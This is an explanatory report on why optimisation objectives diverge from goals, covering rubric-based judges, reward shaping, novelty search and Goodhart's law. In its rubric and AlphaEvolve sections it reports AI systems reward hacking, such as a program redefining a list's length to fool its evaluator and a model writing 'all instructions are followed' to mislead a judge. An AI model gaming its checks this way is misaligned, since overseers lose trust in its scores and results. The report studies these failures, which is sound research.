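If 75% of people prefer Draft B, its score should be about 1.1 higher. No one has to define clarity, but the score comes without an explanation. If the people comparing drafts were in a hurry and chose whichever looked easier, the model would learn to score drafts by how easy they look. A search that optimises hard for a learned score can make such errors worse.

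With a rubric, a person or a model writes the criteria and a language model judges whether each draft meets them. Mary can read the criteria and change one she disagrees with, which she can't easily do with a reward model. But she depends on both the criteria and the judge. A rubric is also more prone to generic criteria, such as "uses clear language", which *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found repeated across many prompts. A model can learn to meet a criterion like "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer says.

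### Is an objective in ordinary words just the goal?

Rubrics raise an objection to the distinction between goals and objectives. A language model can understand English, so Mary could tell it to judge which draft makes the introduction clearer. The objective would then be in the same words as her goal, so there might seem to be no gap between them.

But the judge still has to interpret the words, as it does with the records in Poppins. Draft A says that Hush "learns from each ward", and a lenient judge might accept this as an explanation of how the system works. Draft A, the worse explanation, would then score 10 out of 10 on Mary's original rubric against 7 for Draft B, even though the rubric's wording hasn't changed.

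*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges make errors like this by comparing them with a panel of three stronger models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini, the same model that scores proposals in Poppins, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones. When it erred, it was usually too generous. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed about 92% of the time in both fields.

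They then used each judge to train a model by reinforcement learning. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but both judges made much the same mix of them. They credited criteria that a response only partly met, read in claims that it didn't make, or accepted something loosely related to what the criterion required.

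Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different model, which they trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. During training, they regularly had this judge and a stronger one grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. If the stronger judge were simply too strict by a constant amount, its score would be lower throughout but would still rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the decline could occur if the stronger judge's errors changed during training. To reduce the problem, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion is a fixed target. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in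 medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, though the scores still fell from their peaks.

It is hard to trace which of an ordinary judge's errors a model has learned to exploit, because no one knows all of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by adding known biases to a judge and studying how they trigger reward hacking.

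Even when a judge applies a rubric accurately, the rubric can omit things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly false. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the evidence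 for this explanation is correlational, and they trained only one model per set-up.

A defender of the objection could reply that this result counts against long rubrics and supports plain words, because the panel noticed the decline only when it was free to judge quality broadly. That is a good reason not to assume that a more detailed objective is more faithful. But nobody trained a model to score well on the panel's broad judgement, so the experiment doesn't show how well that judgement would hold up if someone did. The panel members are also language models and may share blind spots with the judges they were checking.

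The objection is right that ordinary words can express much more of a goal than a formula can. Almost any language model would notice that someone had shuffled the words of Draft B. Better judges also narrow the gap considerably. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, switching to the stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. People can also repair an objective written in words once they see how it fails. Early in the work on *AdvancedIF*, a model learned to write things like "all instructions are followed" in its answers to mislead the judge. Adding two criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments. Objectives in words can also be combined with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which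 using rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with a definite answer gave better results than either did alone.

Mary could try to avoid the judge's misreadings by comparing the drafts herself. She knows what she means by "clearer", but she also knows how Hush works, so she may fill in what Draft A leaves out without noticing. For this goal, 20 strangers' answers to four questions are probably a better guide than her own judgement.

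## Why an objective may differ from the goal on purpose

If Mary wants every newcomer to understand Hush, she could make her comprehension test as strict as that goal and pass a draft only when all 20 readers answer all four questions correctly. This score would closely match her goal, but like any all-or-nothing score, it would not reward partial improvement. Drafts A and B would both get zero, and a program rewriting the introduction would have no basis for keeping an edit that raised B from 68 right answers to 75.

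An objective defines what counts as success and gives a search a direction. The strict test defines success well, but it gives the search no direction until a draft happens to pass. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

Giving a program points for partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the introduction must explain four things, one per sentence, and a random rewrite of any sentence has a one in ten chance of working. If the program rewrites all four sentences at once and is told only whether the whole draft passed, it needs 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 attempts on average. If it gets a point for each thing explained, it can work on one sentence at a time and keep what works, which takes about 40 attempts. The reduction is smaller if the sentences affect each other, because a good explanation of one thing may make another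 harder to follow.

A program that could try every possible draft would need only the strict test. People add partial scores because real searches can't do this.

### Mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how experts write objectives for a search of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly so that it scores higher. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores each new program. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function. A run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs.

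The team spent nine months developing an interface with in-house experts, then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. In a 45-minute introduction, the team helped each participant formulate a first research question. Participants then worked on problems of their own choice, and together they created more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Bäuerle and colleagues logged the experiments, collected the messages from a shared discussion channel, and interviewed participants after three or four weeks. Two researchers independently looked for recurring patterns in the transcripts and messages.

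One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible (hyperplanes are the equivalent of flat planes in a space with more dimensions). AlphaEvolve found the easy solutions and then stalled. A team member thought the reward was too sparse, because it didn't indicate whether new ideas were heading in the right direction. If the score is just the number of hyperplanes, all complete sets of six get the same score, even if one of them is very close to working with five.

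The participant asked whether a score of 5.1 could mean six hyperplanes that were close to five. The team member suggested favouring sets in which five hyperplanes do almost all the work over sets in which each of the six does a sixth of it. One formula that would do this is:

score = 5 + (share of edges that only the sixth hyperplane slices)

Lower scores are better. A set that needs its sixth hyperplane for 10% of the edges scores 5.1, and one that needs it for 1% scores 5.01.

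But the participant warned that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". Five hyperplanes that slice 99% of the edges may look nothing like five that slice them all, so the search could spend days improving incomplete sets without getting closer to a complete one. The team member proposed allowing incomplete sets with a high penalty for each missed edge.

The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the score, which the search minimises, is the number of hyperplanes plus 0.1 for each missed edge. Five hyperplanes that miss four edges then score 5.4, while a complete set of six scores 6, so the search would choose the invalid solution over the valid one. With a penalty of 2 per edge, the same five hyperplanes score 13, which is worse than the complete set. Five hyperplanes that miss ten edges score 25, so the score still guides the search towards sets that miss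 fewer edges.

The in-house experts had also found that the most direct statement of a problem wasn't always the best objective. They were trying to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, each touching it and none overlapping. AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it to improve a time-limited search procedure and its starting points than when they asked for the best arrangement directly.

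Participants also had to deal with reward hacking, in which a system raises the score without advancing the goal. One reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". These programs use Python, which lets a program define its own kind of list and set the length that the list returns. An evaluation function that relies on this length can then give a wrong result, even if the function itself is unchanged.

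The interface has two checks to catch such faults before a long run. In the test stage, users run the starting program and the evaluation function in a sandbox and inspect the scores and pictures of the results. A critique agent, a language model prompted with known patterns of reward hacking, also reviews the set-up. Participants used the test stage heavily, and some wrote only a brief description of the problem at first because they expected to correct the system's guesses. But reward hacks were still common in the full runs. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Participants therefore ran short experiments, looked at what had gone wrong, and restarted with a modified version before committing to a run of several days.

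Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", meaning that people work out what problem to pose, and how to pose it, by trying versions on the system and looking at the results. They pair it with sensemaking, the work of interpreting those results. Intentmaking covers both changing an objective to serve the same goal better and changing the goal itself. Nielsen, in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the user's goal evolves. This may be true of some participants, but the one working on hyperplanes wanted a complete set with fewer hyperplanes throughout. Nielsen's division of intent into a loose aspiration, the criteria that make it actionable, and the form that a system can optimise fits this case better, since the participant revised the criteria and the form but kept the aspiration.

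The study is good evidence that even experts have to revise their objectives after seeing what a search does with them. It is weaker evidence that the interface helps, because Bäuerle and colleagues work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, helped participants frame their problems, and had no comparison group working without the new tools. They don't report how often reward hacking occurred with and without the critique agent, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence that many of their solutions work. Several participants' experiments led to published papers, but this doesn't show how much the revisions contributed. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, so they could restart often. And a program can check a mathematical construction far more easily than it can check whether Mary's introduction is clear.

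### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

In reinforcement learning, adding extra rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted to train an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of what went wrong. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

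Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to success. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s′*, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

bonus = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus does not change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

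A small example shows why the agent no longer gains by circling. Suppose a circular track runs from A to B to C and back to A, and the agent can leave it at C to reach the goal. The potentials are 0 at A, 3 at B and 6 at C, and γ is 1. The table compares the potential-based bonus with one that gives 3 points for each step towards the goal and nothing for moving away.

| Step | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
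|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 |

Suppose each step also subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100. With the progress-only bonus, the agent earns 6 points per lap and loses 3, so it always gains by riding another lap before it finishes. With the potential-based bonus, it loses 3 points per lap, as it would with no bonus, so it does best by going straight to the goal.

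The result also holds when later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the three bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. Discounted back to the start of the lap at A, they are worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. More generally, an agent that starts in state *s*₀ and passes through *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on collects bonuses worth:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Everything cancels except −Φ(*s*₀), provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit on their size. The agent can't affect this total by anything it does after the start, so the bonus can't make one policy better than another. (When γ is exactly 1, the theorem instead assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state.)

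In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare potential-based shaping to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A cyclist who rides around a hill and returns to where she started has gained no net height, however much she climbed on the way.

If the bonus doesn't change which policies are best, its only use is to help the agent find them sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as giving the agent better or worse initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The ideal potential is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible. A designer who knew this would already have solved the task, so designers have to estimate it. In a grid where 80% of attempted moves go in the intended direction, Ng and colleagues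 estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

The theorem guarantees only that the bonus preserves the best policies for the original reward. If that reward already misses the designer's goal, the bonus will only help the agent learn the wrong behaviour faster. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful work in robotics had relied on simpler bonuses without this guarantee.

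### Better rewards for limited agents

Giving up the guarantee can be worthwhile when an agent has too little time to learn the best policy anyway. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with a simulated animal that needs to eat. They judged the animal's whole life by a measure of fitness and had it learn from a separate reward. In this report's terms, fitness expresses the designer's goal and the reward is the objective.

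The animal lives for 75,000 time steps in a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the animal can't eat when it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The most literal objective, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Rewards that could also penalise hunger did better, and many that depended on thirst did better still. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry animal's reward by another 0.04. Every reward that did better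 than the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst.

A likely explanation is that an animal rewarded only for food gets no benefit from a drink until it has crossed the grid and eaten, so it takes a long time to connect drinking with the reward. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves its reward immediately. The learning algorithm would in theory find the best policy for the literal reward if it had unlimited experience, but the animal has only one lifetime.

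The size of the penalty was critical. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal was thirsty much less often but ate too little. These rewards also differed from the goal, but they made things worse. Singh and colleagues could tell the harmful rewards from the helpful ones only because they measured fitness separately.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis say that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The right goals are hard to find. Trying each of the 3,240 rewards for one lifetime would take 243 million steps, far more experience than any single animal had. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, because they show only that helpful rewards exist. If the search uses computing that the agent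 could have used, the designer might do better to give the agent a longer period of learning instead, unless many agents can reuse the reward.

### Ignoring the goal during the search

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that some searches do better when nothing rewards them for approaching the goal. They worked on evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. They call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to a solution in a reasonable time. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get out, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction.

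A maze can be deceptive in the same way. If robots score higher for finishing closer to the exit, those that drive into a dead end beside it do well. Robots that set off along the real route, which leads away from the exit at first, score badly, and the search discards them. The score defines success correctly, since only a robot at the exit gets full marks, but it steers the search towards the dead end.

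Novelty search keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already found. It uses the goal only to recognise success and stop. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, it needed significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress to find a robot that could reach the exit. In harder mazes, novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt, while the other search almost always failed. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged walkers that walked significantly further than those the other search produced.

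The main objection is that a maze suits this method unusually well. Suppose the search treats two robots as different when they finish in different places. The walls limit where robots can finish, and one of those places is the exit, so a search that keeps finding new places will probably reach it. Without outer walls, robots could keep finishing in new places further and further away. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project that tested mazes without outer boundaries, says that novelty search struggles when the range of possible behaviours is large, and proposes scoring candidates on both novelty and progress.

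Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search is "not a panacea", but reply that it is often feasible because many programs produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours than programs to explore. This is true, but someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour count, and choosing well depends on knowing something about the goal. Mary could never find a clear introduction by collecting drafts with new wording, because there are too many ways to be unclear. If she instead classified drafts by which of her four questions most readers could answer, there would be only 16 kinds, including the one she wants. Novelty search might then work well for her, largely because she had built her goal into the classification.

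A search can succeed because its objective differs from the user's goal, so the difference is not necessarily an error, as long as someone judges the results by the goal rather than by the score that guided the search. For example, Mary could have a program revise her introduction to increase the number of correct answers from one group of readers, then accept the result only if a new group understands it.

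## Why optimising a proxy can defeat the goal

People described this problem before computers could search through many options. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. He warned that if the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, even its survival. He also described a bottle factory whose program maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

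In the 1970s, other writers made similar points about institutions. The management scholar Steven Kerr (1975) called it folly to reward A while hoping for B. The economist Charles Goodhart (1975), writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) thought that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors. His example was school tests, which can be good evidence of general achievement until the scores become the purpose of teaching. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) popularised the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

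Strathern's wording is too strong as a general rule, because people often improve things by aiming at a measure. It also doesn't specify how bad the result will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. In a milder case than either, optimising the measure still helps, but less than the score suggests.

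### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that a search will defeat its user's goal has four premises:

1. The objective leaves out or mismeasures something that matters to the user.
2. The search can reach options that score well but serve the goal badly.
3. The search selects strongly enough to find those options.
4. Nobody notices and corrects the objective in time.

One reasonable objection is that some objectives leave nothing out. Checkmate is exactly what a chess player wants if she only wants to win, and the mathematician who was slicing edges with hyperplanes could say precisely what a complete solution was. Another is that some mismatches may be sensible. Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and so have good reason to reward one while hoping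 for the other. This is a fair defence of managers, because their employees usually know what the managers are hoping for, whereas a search algorithm has only the objective.

A small error in an objective can also matter a great deal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or go on to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, *M*, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of *M*/20 per step. If *M* is 100 and the agent can reach the goal once every 1,000 steps, going on earns an average of 0.1 per step and staying earns 5. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore never leave the stepping stone.

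A search may also have no bad options to choose from. If Mary's program can only pick one of three drafts she wrote, the worst it can do is pick her worst draft. But people usually run a search because it reaches options they wouldn't have thought of, and they can't check those options in advance. For example, the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve presumably did not expect a program to redefine the length of a list.

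Crude measures often work tolerably well, probably partly because many searches are weak. But a measure's success in a weak search is poor evidence that it will work in a strong one. For example, a measure that is good enough for choosing among ten drafts may be bad for choosing among ten million.

People do correct their objectives, as the mathematicians did after short trial runs. But Wiener worried that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so that their criticism comes too late. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no information about the position of his body. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help a factory owner who monitors only the number of bottles, because the factory will appear to be doing better and better and he won't know that he should use the switch.

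### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four mechanisms, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

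In the extremal case, selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air closest to the ground. Someone who learned the relationship perfectly at low altitudes would make bad predictions if she used it to find the windiest place at any height.

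In the causal case, the intervention changes the relationship. A company might build windmills in a valley based on an accurate model of the wind there. If it builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the model no longer applies.

In the adversarial case, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras to reduce their number, but people bred cobras to collect the reward, and there were eventually more cobras than before.

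The distinctions are useful because each mechanism calls for a different response. More measurements reduce noise, but they would not have helped with the cobras. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. Both objections have some force, because an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms and the regressional case does not require the relationship between score and goal to change. The regressional case is still worth working through because it shows how much damage noise does by itself.

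### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a program writes many drafts of Mary's introduction. Each draft has a goal value *V*, which is how clear it really is, and gets a score *U* that includes an error *X*:

*U* = *V* + *X*

Let *V* and *X* be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since they vary equally, the best estimate is that half of any score is clarity and half is error:

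expected *V*, given *U* = *U* / 2

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so Mary could expect a clarity of 2.51 if she were able to select on clarity itself. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. The expected clarity of the winning draft is half of this, or 1.77.

| Number of drafts | Average score of the winner | Its average goal value | Goal value if Mary could select on clarity |
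|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing by the noisy score gives her about 71% of the gain she would get from a score without noise, however many drafts she compares. The winner is only half as good as it looks, so in this case Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust the winning score. It isn't a reason to stop searching, because comparing more drafts still gives her a better introduction.

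*Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". For Mary, this means shrinking each score according to how noisy it is. If every score is equally noisy, the same draft stays on top, but if the noise differs, the ranking can change. Suppose one draft scores 3 from a careless judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 2 from the original judge. Their expected goal values are 3 / (1 + 2²) = 0.6 and 2 / (1 + 1²) = 1, so she should choose the draft with the lower score.

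This result depends on how the errors are distributed. Normal errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of selection.

To see why, keep *V* as it was, but suppose that every error *X* is at least 1 and that the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*³. A draft could score 10 by having a clarity of about 5 and an error of about 5, or by having ordinary clarity and an error of about 10. The chance that *V* exceeds 5 is about 3 in 10 million and the chance that *X* exceeds 5 is 1 in 125, so the chance of both is about 2 in a billion. The chance of an ordinary draft with an error of about 10 is much higher, about 1 in 1,000, so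 almost every draft that scores 10 will have ordinary clarity.

| Score | Expected goal value with normal errors | Expected goal value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.1 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 would almost never occur, but it would be strong evidence of a good draft. With heavy-tailed errors, Mary should prefer a draft that scores 3 to one that scores 10. If she picked the highest-scoring of a million drafts, she could expect a goal value of about 3.4 with normal errors, but only about 0.04 with heavy-tailed ones, which is barely better than picking a draft at random.

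The theorem covers any search that accepts only options with a score of at least *t*. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent, that *V* has a finite average, that *X* is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed), and that *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*. As *t* increases, the average goal value of the accepted options approaches the average for all options, so in the limit the search neither helps nor harms the user. If instead the error has a light enough tail, and the goal value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the average goal value of the accepted options grows without bound.

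Whether the errors are independent of the goal value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. With Mary's drafts, the judge would score exceptional drafts without error but make errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones, whose goal values lie between −1 and 1. An exceptional draft would score above 8 only if it were worth more than 8, which is far less likely than a large error on an ordinary draft. So nearly all the drafts with the very highest scores would be ordinary ones worth at most 1, even though the judge has no overall bias. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming independence.

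### Leaving something out

An objective can defeat a goal without any noise. Suppose Mary has ten lines of her introduction left to fill. She uses *x* of them to explain how Hush works and *y* to give evidence that it is safe, so *x* + *y* = 10. The first few lines on each subject matter most, so let the value of the result be:

goal = ln *x* + ln *y*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly as its input grows and falls without limit as its input approaches zero. Her program measures only the amount of explanation, so its objective is *x*.

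| Lines of explanation (the objective) | Lines of evidence | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

If she starts with one line of explanation on each subject, the program improves the introduction until it has five. Each further line makes the introduction worse, and at nine lines it is only as good as it was with one. The score rises steadily throughout. If she had tested the program only on drafts with fewer than five lines of explanation, she would have found that a higher score always meant a better introduction.

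In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result. In their model, the goal depends on *L* attributes of the world, and the objective rewards only some of them. The user always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any of them uses limited resources. The search keeps raising the objective's value as long as the resources allow.

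The theorem has two conditions. First, for every level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than *u*. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any continuous objective that increases with the attributes it includes will eventually bring the user's value down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, a search can fully optimise some incomplete objective while the user's value keeps returning to at least a certain level.

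Mary's example meets the compactness condition if the attributes are ln *x* and ln *y*. It also shows why the lower limit matters. If the journal requires at least three lines of evidence, the program has to stop at seven lines of explanation, where the value of her goal is 3.04, a little below the best possible result but far better than where she started. This single constraint makes her objective useful even though it is still incomplete.

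The omission harms her goal because of diminishing returns. If her goal were *x* + *y*, the program could replace evidence with explanation without any loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this in terms of sensitivity, which is roughly how much the goal improves for each unit of resources spent on an attribute. Under some further conditions, overoptimisation is guaranteed if the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute increases.

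The theorem describes where an unlimited search ends up, not how soon the losses begin. It also assumes that the attributes always compete for resources, which is often false. A patient who exercises to lower his blood pressure may also sleep better, even though sleep wasn't in the objective. An omission is most dangerous when the search can improve its score by taking resources away from whatever the objective leaves out.

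Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the search from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain, but the restriction can also prevent improvement. Mary's ten lines are already full, so the program can't add explanation without removing evidence, and she stays at 2.20. In a more realistic case, she would also have to protect a long list of things she hadn't thought of.

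The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. With only one line of explanation, another is worth far more to Mary than a line of evidence, so she lets the program increase *x*. She stops it at five lines of each, when the two become equally valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates like this guarantee improvement if the search wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with how often the person revises the objective, and if the objective always contains the attributes that currently matter most to that person. If the search can destroy things for no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state, by repeatedly trading the attribute that matters most against the one that matters least while everything else stays fixed.

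### Whether any proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward, which here stands for the goal. This condition is very hard to meet, even for a proxy that ranks every outcome correctly.

Suppose that a poor, a good and an excellent draft are worth 0, 8 and 10 to Mary, and that the judge scores them 0, 3 and 10. The judge ranks the drafts correctly. A program that always writes a good draft is worth 8 to Mary and scores 3. One that writes a poor or an excellent draft with equal probability averages 5 on both measures, so it gets a higher average score but is worth less to Mary.

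| Program | Average score | Average value to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Always good | 3 | 8 |
| Half poor, half excellent | 5 | 5 |

Switching to the second program raises the score and lowers the value. The judge ranked the outcomes correctly but misjudged how far apart they were, and a program that can randomise over outcomes can exploit any such error. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when a system can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or one is a rescaled copy of the other. A constant score is safe only because a search can never increase it, and a rescaled copy of the true reward is not really a proxy.

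The result is less bleak when the system has fewer choices. If Mary's program must pick one of the three drafts and always produce it, a higher score never means a worse draft. Skalse and colleagues show that nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist when the system can choose only from a finite set of policies. Their definition is also very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies the wrong way round, even if no search would ever move from one to the other.

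*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how people choose proxies in practice. It starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. On this definition, a self-driving car is reward hacking if it drives worse than people do, but not if it only drives slightly less well than it could have.

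*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. It also proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a proxy repaired by its method does at least as well as the base policy. The weaker definition makes guarantees like this possible, but it also makes them depend on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is a very bad driver, for example, a policy can meet the guarantee and still drive badly.

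With Mary's ten lines, the correlation between the objective and the goal depends on which drafts she looked at. If her usual drafts have between one and four lines of explanation, the objective and the goal rise together, and the correlation is strong. If they have between six and nine, the goal falls as the objective rises, and the correlation is negative. A search for the highest score will soon produce drafts unlike any she looked at.

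### Overoptimised reward models

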